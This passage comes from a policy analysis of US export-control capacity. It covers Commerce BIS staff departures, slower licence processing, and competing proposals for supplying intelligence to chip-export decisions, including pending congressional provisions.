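A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July. Even if it succeeded, the new staff would mostly be enforcement agents, because Congress directed most of the 2026 increase to enforcement. Agents who can trace smuggled servers could not easily do the work of engineers who know why a threshold is set at 4,800.

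The departures have not obviously weakened enforcement. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025) said activity had not necessarily fallen. Total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. But one settlement, with the software company Cadence, made up $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties, and such cases often concern exports from years earlier. Indictments are probably a better measure of current activity, and they rose from 112 to 162.

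There is much less information about the people who supply BIS with intelligence and policy advice. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced in August 2025 that ODNI would cut its staff by more than 40%. It is unclear how much the cuts affected its office for economic security and emerging technologies. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes the National Security Council, which used to drive export control policy, as "gutted". A former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

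The government publishes the total intelligence budget, but not how much of it pays for studying foreign companies. The public budget therefore doesn't show whether the CIA, for instance, has doubled its team of chip analysts since 2022 or disbanded it.

### Slower licences

BIS took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren compared 2025 with 2023 and asked whether reduced staffing was the reason. But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so the staff departures of 2025 can't have caused most of the increase.

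The average may also leave out the worst delays, because it covers only the applications that BIS has finished. If BIS receives 100 applications, decides 80 of them in 50 days each and takes a year to decide the other 20, the average will be 50 days until those 20 are decided, and then it will rise to 113. In the summer of 2025, a US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, Marine Link reported.

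Companies report much longer waits than BIS does. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026, most of them large chip companies. More than half said reviews took over 180 days on average, and only 22% said reviews stayed within the 90-day limit. CSIS warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. The median reported review time was 210 days for companies that sell mainly to China and 135 for the others, though sales to China may need more careful review.

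Another survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), found that 30% of companies thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other reviewing agencies. The council's members do business with China, so they have an interest in faster approvals, but that doesn't easily explain why they rated BIS worse than the Defense and Energy departments, which also recommend refusals.

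Staff shortages only partly explain why BIS processed fewer applications in 2025. It processed about 30,500, a fifth fewer than in 2023, and roughly the same share of Export Administration's staff left. But the government also shut down for 43 days, and the person who spoke to Bloomberg said companies had submitted 15% fewer applications than in 2024.

Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. At about 120 applications per working day, spending five minutes on each would take him ten hours a day. The person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control by its leaders had caused a backlog. If tighter control did cause it, hiring more licensing officers would mostly increase the number of applications waiting for Kessler's review.

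CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) quotes former officials who allege "micromanaging" and failures to act on evidence of smuggling, problems that more staff would not fix. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reported that Commerce had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite intelligence agencies' concerns.

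### Matching skills to questions

The lack of business expertise that senior officials complained about was one of several gaps, because each question behind an export control needs a different specialist.

| Question | Specialist | Material they need | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What yield can a factory reach? | Process engineer | Teardowns, tool deliveries, secret production data | Whether the factory can afford to run at that yield |
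| Could the buyer switch to another supplier? | Supply-chain economist | Toolmakers' accounts, prices, trade data | Whether the other machine works as well |
| Who controls the buyer? | Accountant or corporate lawyer | Company registers, loan agreements, audited accounts | Control through family or political ties |
| Does the buyer work for the army? | Chinese-language researcher | Tenders, job advertisements, patents | Contracts that nobody published |
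| What can a new AI model do? | Machine-learning engineer | Model weights, computing time, unpublished tests | How the developer got its chips |

Suppose BIS is considering a control on machines that bond dies together. A process engineer might find that a Chinese machine does the job at half the speed. An economist might find that its maker can deliver 20 a year when Huawei needs 100. A researcher reading tenders might then discover that the maker has just ordered parts for 60 more. BIS would reach a different conclusion about whether the control was worthwhile from each finding alone, so the specialists need to work on the same question at the same time.

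They also need to know the particular industry. An engineer who understands logic chips may know little about high-bandwidth memory, and nothing about biotechnology or quantum computers, which BIS also controls, so a government might need several such teams. Some exporters in the CSIS survey complained that BIS had too few people with enough technical knowledge of semiconductors, the industry it has probably focused on most.

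### Data and secure systems

BIS and the departments that review licences use four separate systems. BIS processes applications in an unclassified database, then sends them to the other departments through a classified database that the Defense Department runs. BIS keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website, which reviewers need permission to enter, and circulates some information by classified email before meetings.

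GAO found that this arrangement can keep a report from the person who needs it. Energy Department officials said they did not always know that a report on a buyer existed. A reviewer could therefore approve a sale to a Malaysian distributor without having seen an intelligence analyst's assessment of it. BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to start modernising its systems, which seems low compared with the cost of hundreds of new agents.

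Reviewers' work can also be undone after a decision. Defense officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the departments had agreed on, such as limits on what a buyer may do with an item. BIS acknowledged doing this in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Defense officials found the changes only when they searched old licences for precedents.

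BIS collects very little information at the buyer's premises before it decides on a licence. It completed 1,840 checks abroad in fiscal 2025, but only 54, about one for every 560 applications, took place before it issued a licence. The other 1,786 came after shipment, when a bad result can support a penalty but may not bring the goods back. The shortage of early checks is perhaps the best argument for 40 more officers overseas, provided they use some of their time for checks before licensing.

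The data also has a gap for goods that are re-exported from the first country they reach. An American exporter files a record when a server leaves for Malaysia, but if somebody later flies it to China, any record of that flight is in Malaysia. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said the bureau would benefit from more information about controlled goods leaving third countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025).

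Analysts can buy some of the missing data through commercial subscriptions, which cover company ownership, shipping, chip teardowns and satellite images. A useful archive also keeps copies of Chinese tenders in case someone deletes them. To combine this material with intercepted messages, an analyst needs a security clearance, a secure room and a way to bring the commercial data into it. Without all three, one person may see the ownership records and another the intercept, and neither will notice that they concern the same company.

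### Hiring and keeping specialists

BIS's request for 38 technical experts comes to about $308,000 each, though this isn't all salary. The main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and an experienced chip designer or machine-learning engineer can earn well above that in the private sector. The government can offer interesting work and a sense of public service, but these probably appeal less to someone who would spend most of the day classifying goods.

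Security checks also make hiring harder, because a high-level clearance often takes many months and a good candidate may accept another job while waiting. The checks can be especially slow for people who have lived or worked abroad or have relatives there. These people often have the most relevant experience, such as an engineer who worked in a Taiwanese chip factory or a researcher who studied in Shanghai. Investigators have good reason to examine such ties, since a foreign government could use them to pressure an analyst.

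Agencies also have to retain their specialists. They often promote people by making them managers, so an analyst who has spent five years learning about memory chips may have to stop studying them to earn more. Expertise in export controls is valuable outside government too. Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop* reported that two lawyers who had spent years on the subject at the Justice and Commerce departments were starting a private firm together. Nine of the senior Export Administration officials whom Bloomberg counted as having left had been at BIS for a decade or more, and new recruits could take nearly as long to acquire that experience.

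### What outsiders can supply

Contractors can provide translators, programmers and sometimes cleared analysts faster than an agency can hire them. Commerce used a contractor to plan the structure of its supply chain office. But officials must make the licensing decisions themselves, and they need enough expertise to notice when a contractor is wrong. A consultancy that also works for chip companies has a conflict of interest.

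The Energy Department's national laboratories employ cleared physicists and computer engineers and run some of the largest computers in the world, so they are well placed to judge what a processor could add to research on nuclear weapons. They have less experience with commercial chip factories, where the question is often whether a product can make money.

Commercial data firms can cover far more companies than an agency could, but they sell the same information to other customers, and they can't intercept messages or recruit informants. An agency that requests everything on one Malaysian distributor also reveals to the firm whom the government is investigating. It can avoid this by buying the whole database, at a higher price. Different firms' data may also rely on the same inputs, as the private estimates of Huawei's output do.

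Chip companies have the most current knowledge, and BIS seems to be hearing less of it. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a bureau that is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also reports less public engagement, though the firm expected more activity in the second half of 2026. CSIS recommends reviving the technical advisory committees. That would cost much less than hiring engineers, but the members' employers have a stake in the advice.

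### What allied governments can find out

Some of the facts that American analysts have to estimate are in the sales records of companies in allied countries.

| Government | Company | What the company is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, which makes lithography machines | Which Chinese factories have its machines and how heavily they use them |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, which makes etching machines | How many machines Chinese memory makers have bought |
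| South Korea | Samsung, which makes high-bandwidth memory | Which distributors took delivery before the 2024 controls |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes chips for other companies | Who placed the orders for dies that ended up in Huawei's processors |

Each of these governments can question its own company through its licensing system, whereas an American agency might have to spy to get the same answer, so their intelligence services may need fewer people for questions about sales. That access doesn't give them the same advantage in judging what SMIC will do with the machines, or what a Chinese competitor will be able to build in two years. It is unclear how many analysts any of the four has for that work.

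Exporters in the CSIS survey said that most allied governments finished licence reviews within 60 days, while the United States took six to 12 months or longer. British figures suggest a smaller difference. In early 2026, British officials completed 92% of standard applications in their new computer system within 60 working days, or about 84 calendar days, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. The government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025* acknowledges that licensing fell short of its targets that year, partly because of the change of systems. British officials handle about 11,000 standard decisions a year, around a third of the American workload.

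In its annual report, BIS acknowledges the gaps between American and allied rules on chipmaking equipment. Getting allies to close those gaps, or to share what their companies know, takes staff who deal with allied governments regularly. BIS set up an International Policy Office for this under President Biden, but several people told Bloomberg that the office had no staff by April 2026.

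## Proposals for organising the work

Several former officials and research groups have published plans for getting better intelligence to the people who decide on export controls. The plans differ mainly over where the analysts should work: inside BIS, in a new national centre, in a public body outside the intelligence agencies, or in a stronger intelligence office at the Commerce Department. No government has published results from trying any of these plans on export controls, so the case for each rests on argument and comparisons with other fields.

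The closest thing to a trial is a three-year pilot, begun in fiscal 2023, to assess whether the agencies should support Commerce's work on export controls and foreign investment. Senator Mark Warner wrote it into a defence bill. In January 2024 ODNI told The Washington Times (2024) that the pilot was continuing and that ODNI had made no final determination. A public evaluation of the pilot would probably be more useful than most of the articles on the subject.

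### Intelligence officers inside BIS

Chung's September 2025 plan is the smallest. The intelligence agencies would lend BIS about ten people who already work on computing and chip smuggling, and ODNI would provide temporary secure offices and networks. Chung thinks the agencies could arrange this by written agreement, without a new law or budget. Chung seems right that no new law is needed, because the 2023 provision reproduced on Congress.wiki already lets the Director of National Intelligence post civilian staff to BIS.

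Later, the officers would join a larger unit in the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which, in Chung's account, now does little more than keep agencies from interfering with one another's cases. The unit would pick targets, vet buyers and guide collection. It would also look for ways around planned rules before BIS issued them. A team with that job in 2022 might well have noticed that a chip designer could escape the first threshold just by slowing the link between chips.

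The main attraction is that licensing officers and intelligence agencies could ask each other questions. An officer who now receives a single report by email could ask a colleague what else the agencies know about the buyer and get an answer before the 30-day deadline.

The ten people would be free for BIS, but their own agencies would lose them. If each worked 230 days a year and spent three days on a case, together they would handle only about 770 cases a year, or 2% of the roughly 38,000 licence applications. Chung accepts that a pilot wouldn't solve the problem of scale and wants Congress to pay for permanent secure offices and classified systems at BIS.

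Chung would also use the Unverified List more, which names foreign firms whose legitimacy BIS cannot confirm. Intelligence staff would keep adding firms with links to the Chinese government. The proposal has some appeal because most automated flags may be wrong, and the Unverified List, as a lighter measure, harms an innocent company less than the Entity List does.

The plan is mostly about catching smugglers. Targeting officers would be little help in estimating SMIC's yield or deciding where to set a threshold. But the Bureau of Industry and Security says its Office of Technology Evaluation already uses all-source intelligence to study foreign availability and the effectiveness of controls. Two or three of the ten could work there.

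### A national centre

SCSP proposed its National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center in 2022. James Tingle, who had worked on intelligence at the Pentagon and on trade security at the Department of Homeland Security, called for a similar body in *The Case for an Economic Fusion Center to Prevent Strategic Surprise* (2025). Both plans are modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to combine what different agencies knew about terrorists.

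SCSP's proposed centre would track foreign industries, supply chains and individual companies in near real time, and forecast how other countries would react to American measures. SCSP also wants a separate career track for analysts of foreign companies, with training modelled on the two- to three-month courses that investment banks give graduates. Analysts could leave for industry and return without harming their careers. Tingle puts more weight on warning, for example when Chinese companies quietly buy into ports or biotechnology firms and no department is looking at the whole pattern.

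A centre would have a wider view than BIS. For the same company, BIS may see a licence application, while Treasury sees a payment and the investment screening committee sees a share purchase. A centre could also share scarce specialists among departments. BIS might not have enough work to keep a memory engineer busy all year, but a centre serving several departments probably would.

Tingle doesn't estimate the cost, but would limit it by enlarging ODNI's existing economic security office. The Cipher Brief article suggests much the same, and would let the office write its own all-source analysis and plan collection. ODNI has since been cutting back instead. When it announced staff cuts in August 2025, it said that other parts of the organisation would absorb three of its centres, including the one on weapons proliferation, ExecutiveGov reported. ODNI says its economic security office has had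 an "elevated role" under President Trump, but part of that role is supporting trade negotiations, in which export controls may be offered as a concession.

BIS would also be only one of the centre's many customers, and a licence decision due within a few weeks might not take priority. SCSP responds that the centre could second analysts to departments. This would make its plan compatible with Chung's, though both would recruit from the same small group of people.

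Tingle acknowledged that the administration was shrinking bodies of this kind and preferred tightly controlled decisions, and that its tariffs and public rebukes had made companies warier of cooperating. Tingle hoped that the administration's worries about China would still create demand for a centre. ODNI announced its cuts two months later.

### Counterterrorism and Treasury as models

The comparison with counterterrorism works fairly well for checking buyers. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), five Republican senators describe the counterterrorism centre as originally conceived as a place where investigators could ask whether intelligence files linked a suspect to a foreign terrorist group. A licensing officer checking an unfamiliar distributor needs almost the same service.

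The counterterrorism centre is a poor model for most of the other questions. Analysts have to estimate SMIC's yield, for example, because they can't find it by matching names across databases. Every refused licence also costs an exporter sales, a loss that officials don't have to weigh when they stop a bombing, and most of what Chinese companies buy is legal. The centre was meant to fix agencies' failure to share what they knew. Sharing information more widely may change nothing if officials already have it and wait, as they seem to have done with Megaspeed.

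Chung and Kilcrease (2024), in *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity*, both prefer the example of the Treasury Department, which built up its own intelligence staff after 2001 to go after terrorists' money. Emily Kilcrease, a former Commerce and trade official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared three programmes for a Senate committee. Treasury has its own analysts for sanctions. For foreign investment cases, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence provides a coordinated assessment of every transaction under review. For export controls, Commerce has an analytic office that supports enforcement. Kilcrease thought intelligence should also help officials make licensing decisions and write new rules, but she did not endorse a particular plan.

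The contrast with investment screening is slightly unfair to BIS, which reviews tens of thousands of cases a year while the investment committee reviews hundreds. Treasury also has advantages that BIS can't copy. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and many dollar payments pass through American banks, where officials can block them, whereas a server shipped to Malaysia can be sent on to China without any American company handling it again. A bank cut off from the dollar has few good substitutes, while a chipmaker refused an American etching machine may be able to buy a Japanese one. Treasury also faced no large American industry that wanted to keep terrorists as customers, whereas American chip companies want to keep their Chinese customers.

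### Open-source analysis outside the agencies

CSET would put the work in a National S&T (science and technology) Analysis Center, outside the intelligence agencies and independent like the National Science Foundation. Its tasks would include following foreign research, looking for unwanted technology transfer and advising on research spending. CSET says China has more than 60,000 people collecting and analysing foreign science from open sources. Part of their job is to help China exploit others' discoveries, so the figure isn't a target for the United States.

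An outside centre could do several things that intelligence agencies find hard. It could hire a Chinese-speaking engineer with relatives in Shanghai without waiting for a high-level clearance. It could also compare American and Chinese products directly, ask toolmakers for their views and publish the results for others to correct. SCSP points out that the US government published translations of foreign media, which scholars of China relied on, until 2013.

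Open sources are becoming harder to access, though. According to SCSP, some Chinese sites now require real names, local phone numbers or official identity numbers, and organisations change or remove pages when they learn that foreigners are reading them. It is not obvious that a civilian science agency should get round these barriers. The features SCSP prefers include a mix of staff with and without clearances. One of its four possible designs is an independent agency with a small branch inside the intelligence community, which would pass material in both directions. The others are a new intelligence agency, a coordinating office in ODNI, and getting existing analysts to use open sources more. SCSP doubts that the last two would produce enough skilled collectors.

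In *Building the analytic capacity to support critical technology strategy*, Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University proposes a cheaper and slower approach, starting with a pilot that would cost perhaps $10 million a year. A full programme would follow, with about $20 million a year from Congress and $30 million from the agencies that commission studies. The full programme would cost about a fifth of BIS's 2026 budget. Experts at universities and companies would do most of the analysis, under managers who serve three to five years.

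Fuchs's proposed programme would not take on problems that need an answer within days or monitor supply chains permanently, so it could not help with a licence decision due next month. It could, however, spend six months studying whether a control on die-bonding machines would remain effective. Agencies on its advisory board would have to say publicly how they would act on its recommendations. This may be the most useful part of the plan, because outsiders could see when an agency had ignored advice.

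### Making Commerce's office a member

The Commerce Department already has an intelligence office, which is its main contact with the intelligence agencies and gives its leaders classified briefings, according to the department's *Office of Intelligence*. Unlike the equivalent offices at State and Treasury, it isn't one of the 18 members of the intelligence community. SCSP wants Commerce, at a minimum, to combine the industry data it already collects with intelligence reporting. The Cipher Brief article recommends a larger office and more BIS staff with security clearances, so that they can help decide what the agencies collect.

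Full membership would go further, because the office could expect money from the intelligence budget, a regular say in setting collection priorities and its own analysts. BIS would then depend less on borrowed staff and favours.

But membership would also subject the office to the restrictions that CSET wants to avoid. An American corporation counts as a "U.S. person" under the executive order on intelligence activities, so the office would have to handle Nvidia's sales records under the rules that limit how intelligence agencies handle information about Americans. This could make it harder for the office to use some of the best data available to it.

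According to the five senators, Congress set up the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office in 2002 to combine reports on terrorist threats and widened its mission in 2007, and by 2021 the office was analysing domestic terrorism with no foreign connection. The senators are Republicans writing mainly about the Biden administration, and their account is one-sided. Still, an intelligence office in a department that regulates Americans could easily and gradually start studying them. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting a Commerce office to foreign companies from the start.

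### What Congress has enacted and proposed

The latest intelligence authorisation act became law in December 2025 as part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It requires agencies to remove DeepSeek's application from national security systems, which protects government computers but does not help with export licensing decisions.

U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate committee approved by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, could matter more. Section 606 would require the Director of National Intelligence to seek to set up a counterintelligence office inside Commerce by January 2028. Besides protecting against foreign spies, the office would make sure that Commerce officials get relevant finished intelligence and that the Secretary's requests go out on time. It would also find ways for Commerce's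 experts, including those without clearances, to share what they know with the agencies. ODNI would pay for the staff, who would normally stay at least two years, and early recruits would get a 10% bonus. The proposal is close to Chung's plan, but it would not require anyone in the office to work on export controls.

The more ambitious Section 709 would require the Director to give the President and the intelligence committees a written assessment of the risks at least 90 days before Commerce licensed an export of AI technology. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, would prepare it. The assessment would cover the recipient country's own controls, its ties to China, the likely military and surveillance uses, and the consequences if the technology spread beyond that country. The committee said it knew of no formal mechanism that guarantees such an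 assessment before a major export.

As written, the section looks unworkable. It covers chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and American model weights, with no exception for small orders or close allies. The assessment alone would use up the 90 days that BIS has for an application. If only 2% of applications fell under the rule, the council would have to write about 760 assessments a year, or three every working day. It would probably resort to templates. Exempting orders below a minimum value or number of chips would fix most of this. The section also doesn't provide for BIS to receive a copy of the assessment.

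Several shorter provisions bear on the same problem:

| Section | What it would do | Possible effect on export controls |
|---|---|---|
| 603 | Put the agencies' analytic standards into law | Analysts could cite a statute when someone presses them to change a judgment |
| 604 | Bar one ODNI account from funding analytic work with non-profits that take money from most foreign governments | A think tank with Japanese government funding might be excluded |
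| 605 | Place intelligence staff at technology companies for a time | More analysts would understand the industry |
| 609 | Confirm that the Director may share intelligence with other federal agencies | BIS could receive it without Commerce joining the intelligence community |
| 807 | Ban payments in return for national security licences | It might rule out deals like the 15% share of H20 sales |

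In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version, which would expand open-source intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov. A separate House bill, the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act*, would have technical advisory committees advise Commerce on supply chains, adversaries' technology and where to set thresholds. Committee approval is an early step, and the House and Senate would still have to agree on one text.

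### Sharing with allies and publishing intelligence

Chung wants faster declassification to accompany the standing exchange with chip-producing allies, so that officials can show partners their evidence. The Senate committee also wants more "intelligence diplomacy", which means sharing intelligence on a particular issue to win support for a policy. For example, a Dutch official might block the sale of a machine to a factory after seeing good evidence that the factory was supplying a military laboratory.

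Intelligence can remove only some of the obstacles, however. Kilcrease lists three: allies disagree with Washington about how dangerous China is, most have no easy legal way to impose controls that international groups haven't agreed on, and their staffs are smaller. Evidence may help with the first, though an ally can accept every fact in an American report and still think a sale is worth making.

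Chung also proposes publishing sanitised intelligence for exporters, such as the naming habits of shell companies, common procurement patterns and places goods often pass through. Exporters could use it the day it is published, without a security clearance. Chung cites the precedent of the United States releasing intelligence before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which undercut Russian disinformation and rallied allies.

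The invasion warning was an easier case for publication because the troops were visible on commercial satellite images and the invasion soon proved the warning right. Publishing intelligence about smuggling can alert the smugglers. If they read that investigators look for a certain kind of company name, they can choose another, and one channel for smuggled memory seems to have closed after SemiAnalysis described it. A mistaken warning could also ruin an honest distributor. Publication probably makes most sense when stopping the trade is worth more than continuing to watch it.

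### Whether closeness would bend the analysis

Officers who sit with an enforcement team may come to share its goals and treat weak links as proof. They may also soften a judgment that would embarrass their colleagues. The usual remedy is to keep officers separate from the team, but separation hasn't been much protection against pressure lately. Tingle recalls that a political appointee at ODNI asked analysts at the National Intelligence Council to "rethink" an assessment that contradicted White House aims. ODNI also eliminated its long-range forecasting group, complaining in part that the group's analysis conflicted with the administration's priorities. Both events took place far from any licensing desk, and the council would write the assessments under section 709.

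Keeping analysts at a distance also risks delivering intelligence after officials have made up their minds, when it is of little use. It seems better to put some analysts close to the decision and protect them in other ways. Their home agencies could write their performance reviews, and analysts elsewhere could recheck a sample of their judgments. The Senate bill would go partway towards this by putting most staff in the new Commerce office under the Director's authority, though the Commerce Secretary would appoint and supervise the deputy head.

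### Whether companies would still share data

In return for their openness, companies would get Chung's firewall between compliance reports and intelligence tasking, and warnings that help them avoid violations. This is a reasonable bargain, but Chung offers no evidence of how companies would respond.

The firewall needn't block every use of company data. BIS could ask the agencies about a foreign buyer's name, address and bank without passing on the exporter's prices or designs. That would be enough for most checks on end users, but an analyst estimating a Chinese factory's yield would need more, such as how often a toolmaker's engineers replace parts. Companies might share such information more willingly with a civilian centre like the one CSET proposes, particularly if it combined several firms' answers before anyone else saw them.

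### Too little intelligence or too little will

Chung expects intelligence to ease the tension between promoting and restricting exports by making controls more precise. If BIS could show which buyers worked for the Chinese military, it could restrict those buyers and leave other trade alone. But more intelligence could also reveal more companies to restrict, which would give exporters more to complain about. Chung favours a rule that automatically covers any firm majority-owned by listed companies. Under that rule, every hidden shareholding that analysts found would extend the restrictions to another firm.

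Chung also writes that policy trade-offs inside the government block closer cooperation more than a lack of technical capacity does. If so, ten more officers might mostly produce better reports that nobody acts on. None of the four plans seems likely to have got Megaspeed listed much sooner.

Rules that force officials to answer would address this more directly. Fuchs's public comments are one example. A narrower section 709 would be another, since members of Congress would know what the Director had said before Commerce approved a sale. Congress could also require a notice whenever the End-User Review Committee missed its 30-day deadline. None of this would stop a President from putting a trade deal first, which may sometimes be the right decision.

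Some enforcement may need less intelligence than these plans assume. Kilcrease cites a CNAS proposal to spend $10 million to $12 million on a registry of AI chips with random inspections. Chung mentions tools that could confirm a chip's location without revealing what its owner is computing. If these tools work, BIS could learn that a chip had moved without first finding out who moved it, but location alone wouldn't show who was renting the chip.

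### Controls that intelligence cannot rescue

An export control can fail even when the analysts are right. Kilcrease gives the example of satellite technology, where the United States restricted exports, Europe did not impose similar controls, and European firms helped China's satellite industry advance. American companies lost sales with little harm to China, and better information about the Chinese buyers would not have prevented this.

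Kilcrease is also doubtful about rules that extend American controls to goods made abroad with American tools. Such rules give foreign factories a reason to switch to Dutch or Japanese tools, and the rules no longer apply to factories that switch. Huawei responded to one such rule by investing more in its own chip capacity, with some success. If a control speeds up the target's industry in this way, catching more smugglers may only increase the pressure to build at home.

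Intelligence could be useful if it persuaded officials not to impose a control, or to wait until allies agreed. Most of the plans aim to strengthen controls, and few assign anyone to tell BIS when a control isn't worth having. Kilcrease comes closest by proposing offices at Commerce and Treasury that would evaluate export controls and investment screening, including their cost to American companies. Kilcrease told the Senate that only sanctions had such an office. The duties of BIS's own technology office include assessing the effectiveness of controls, so Congress could start by asking what it has found.
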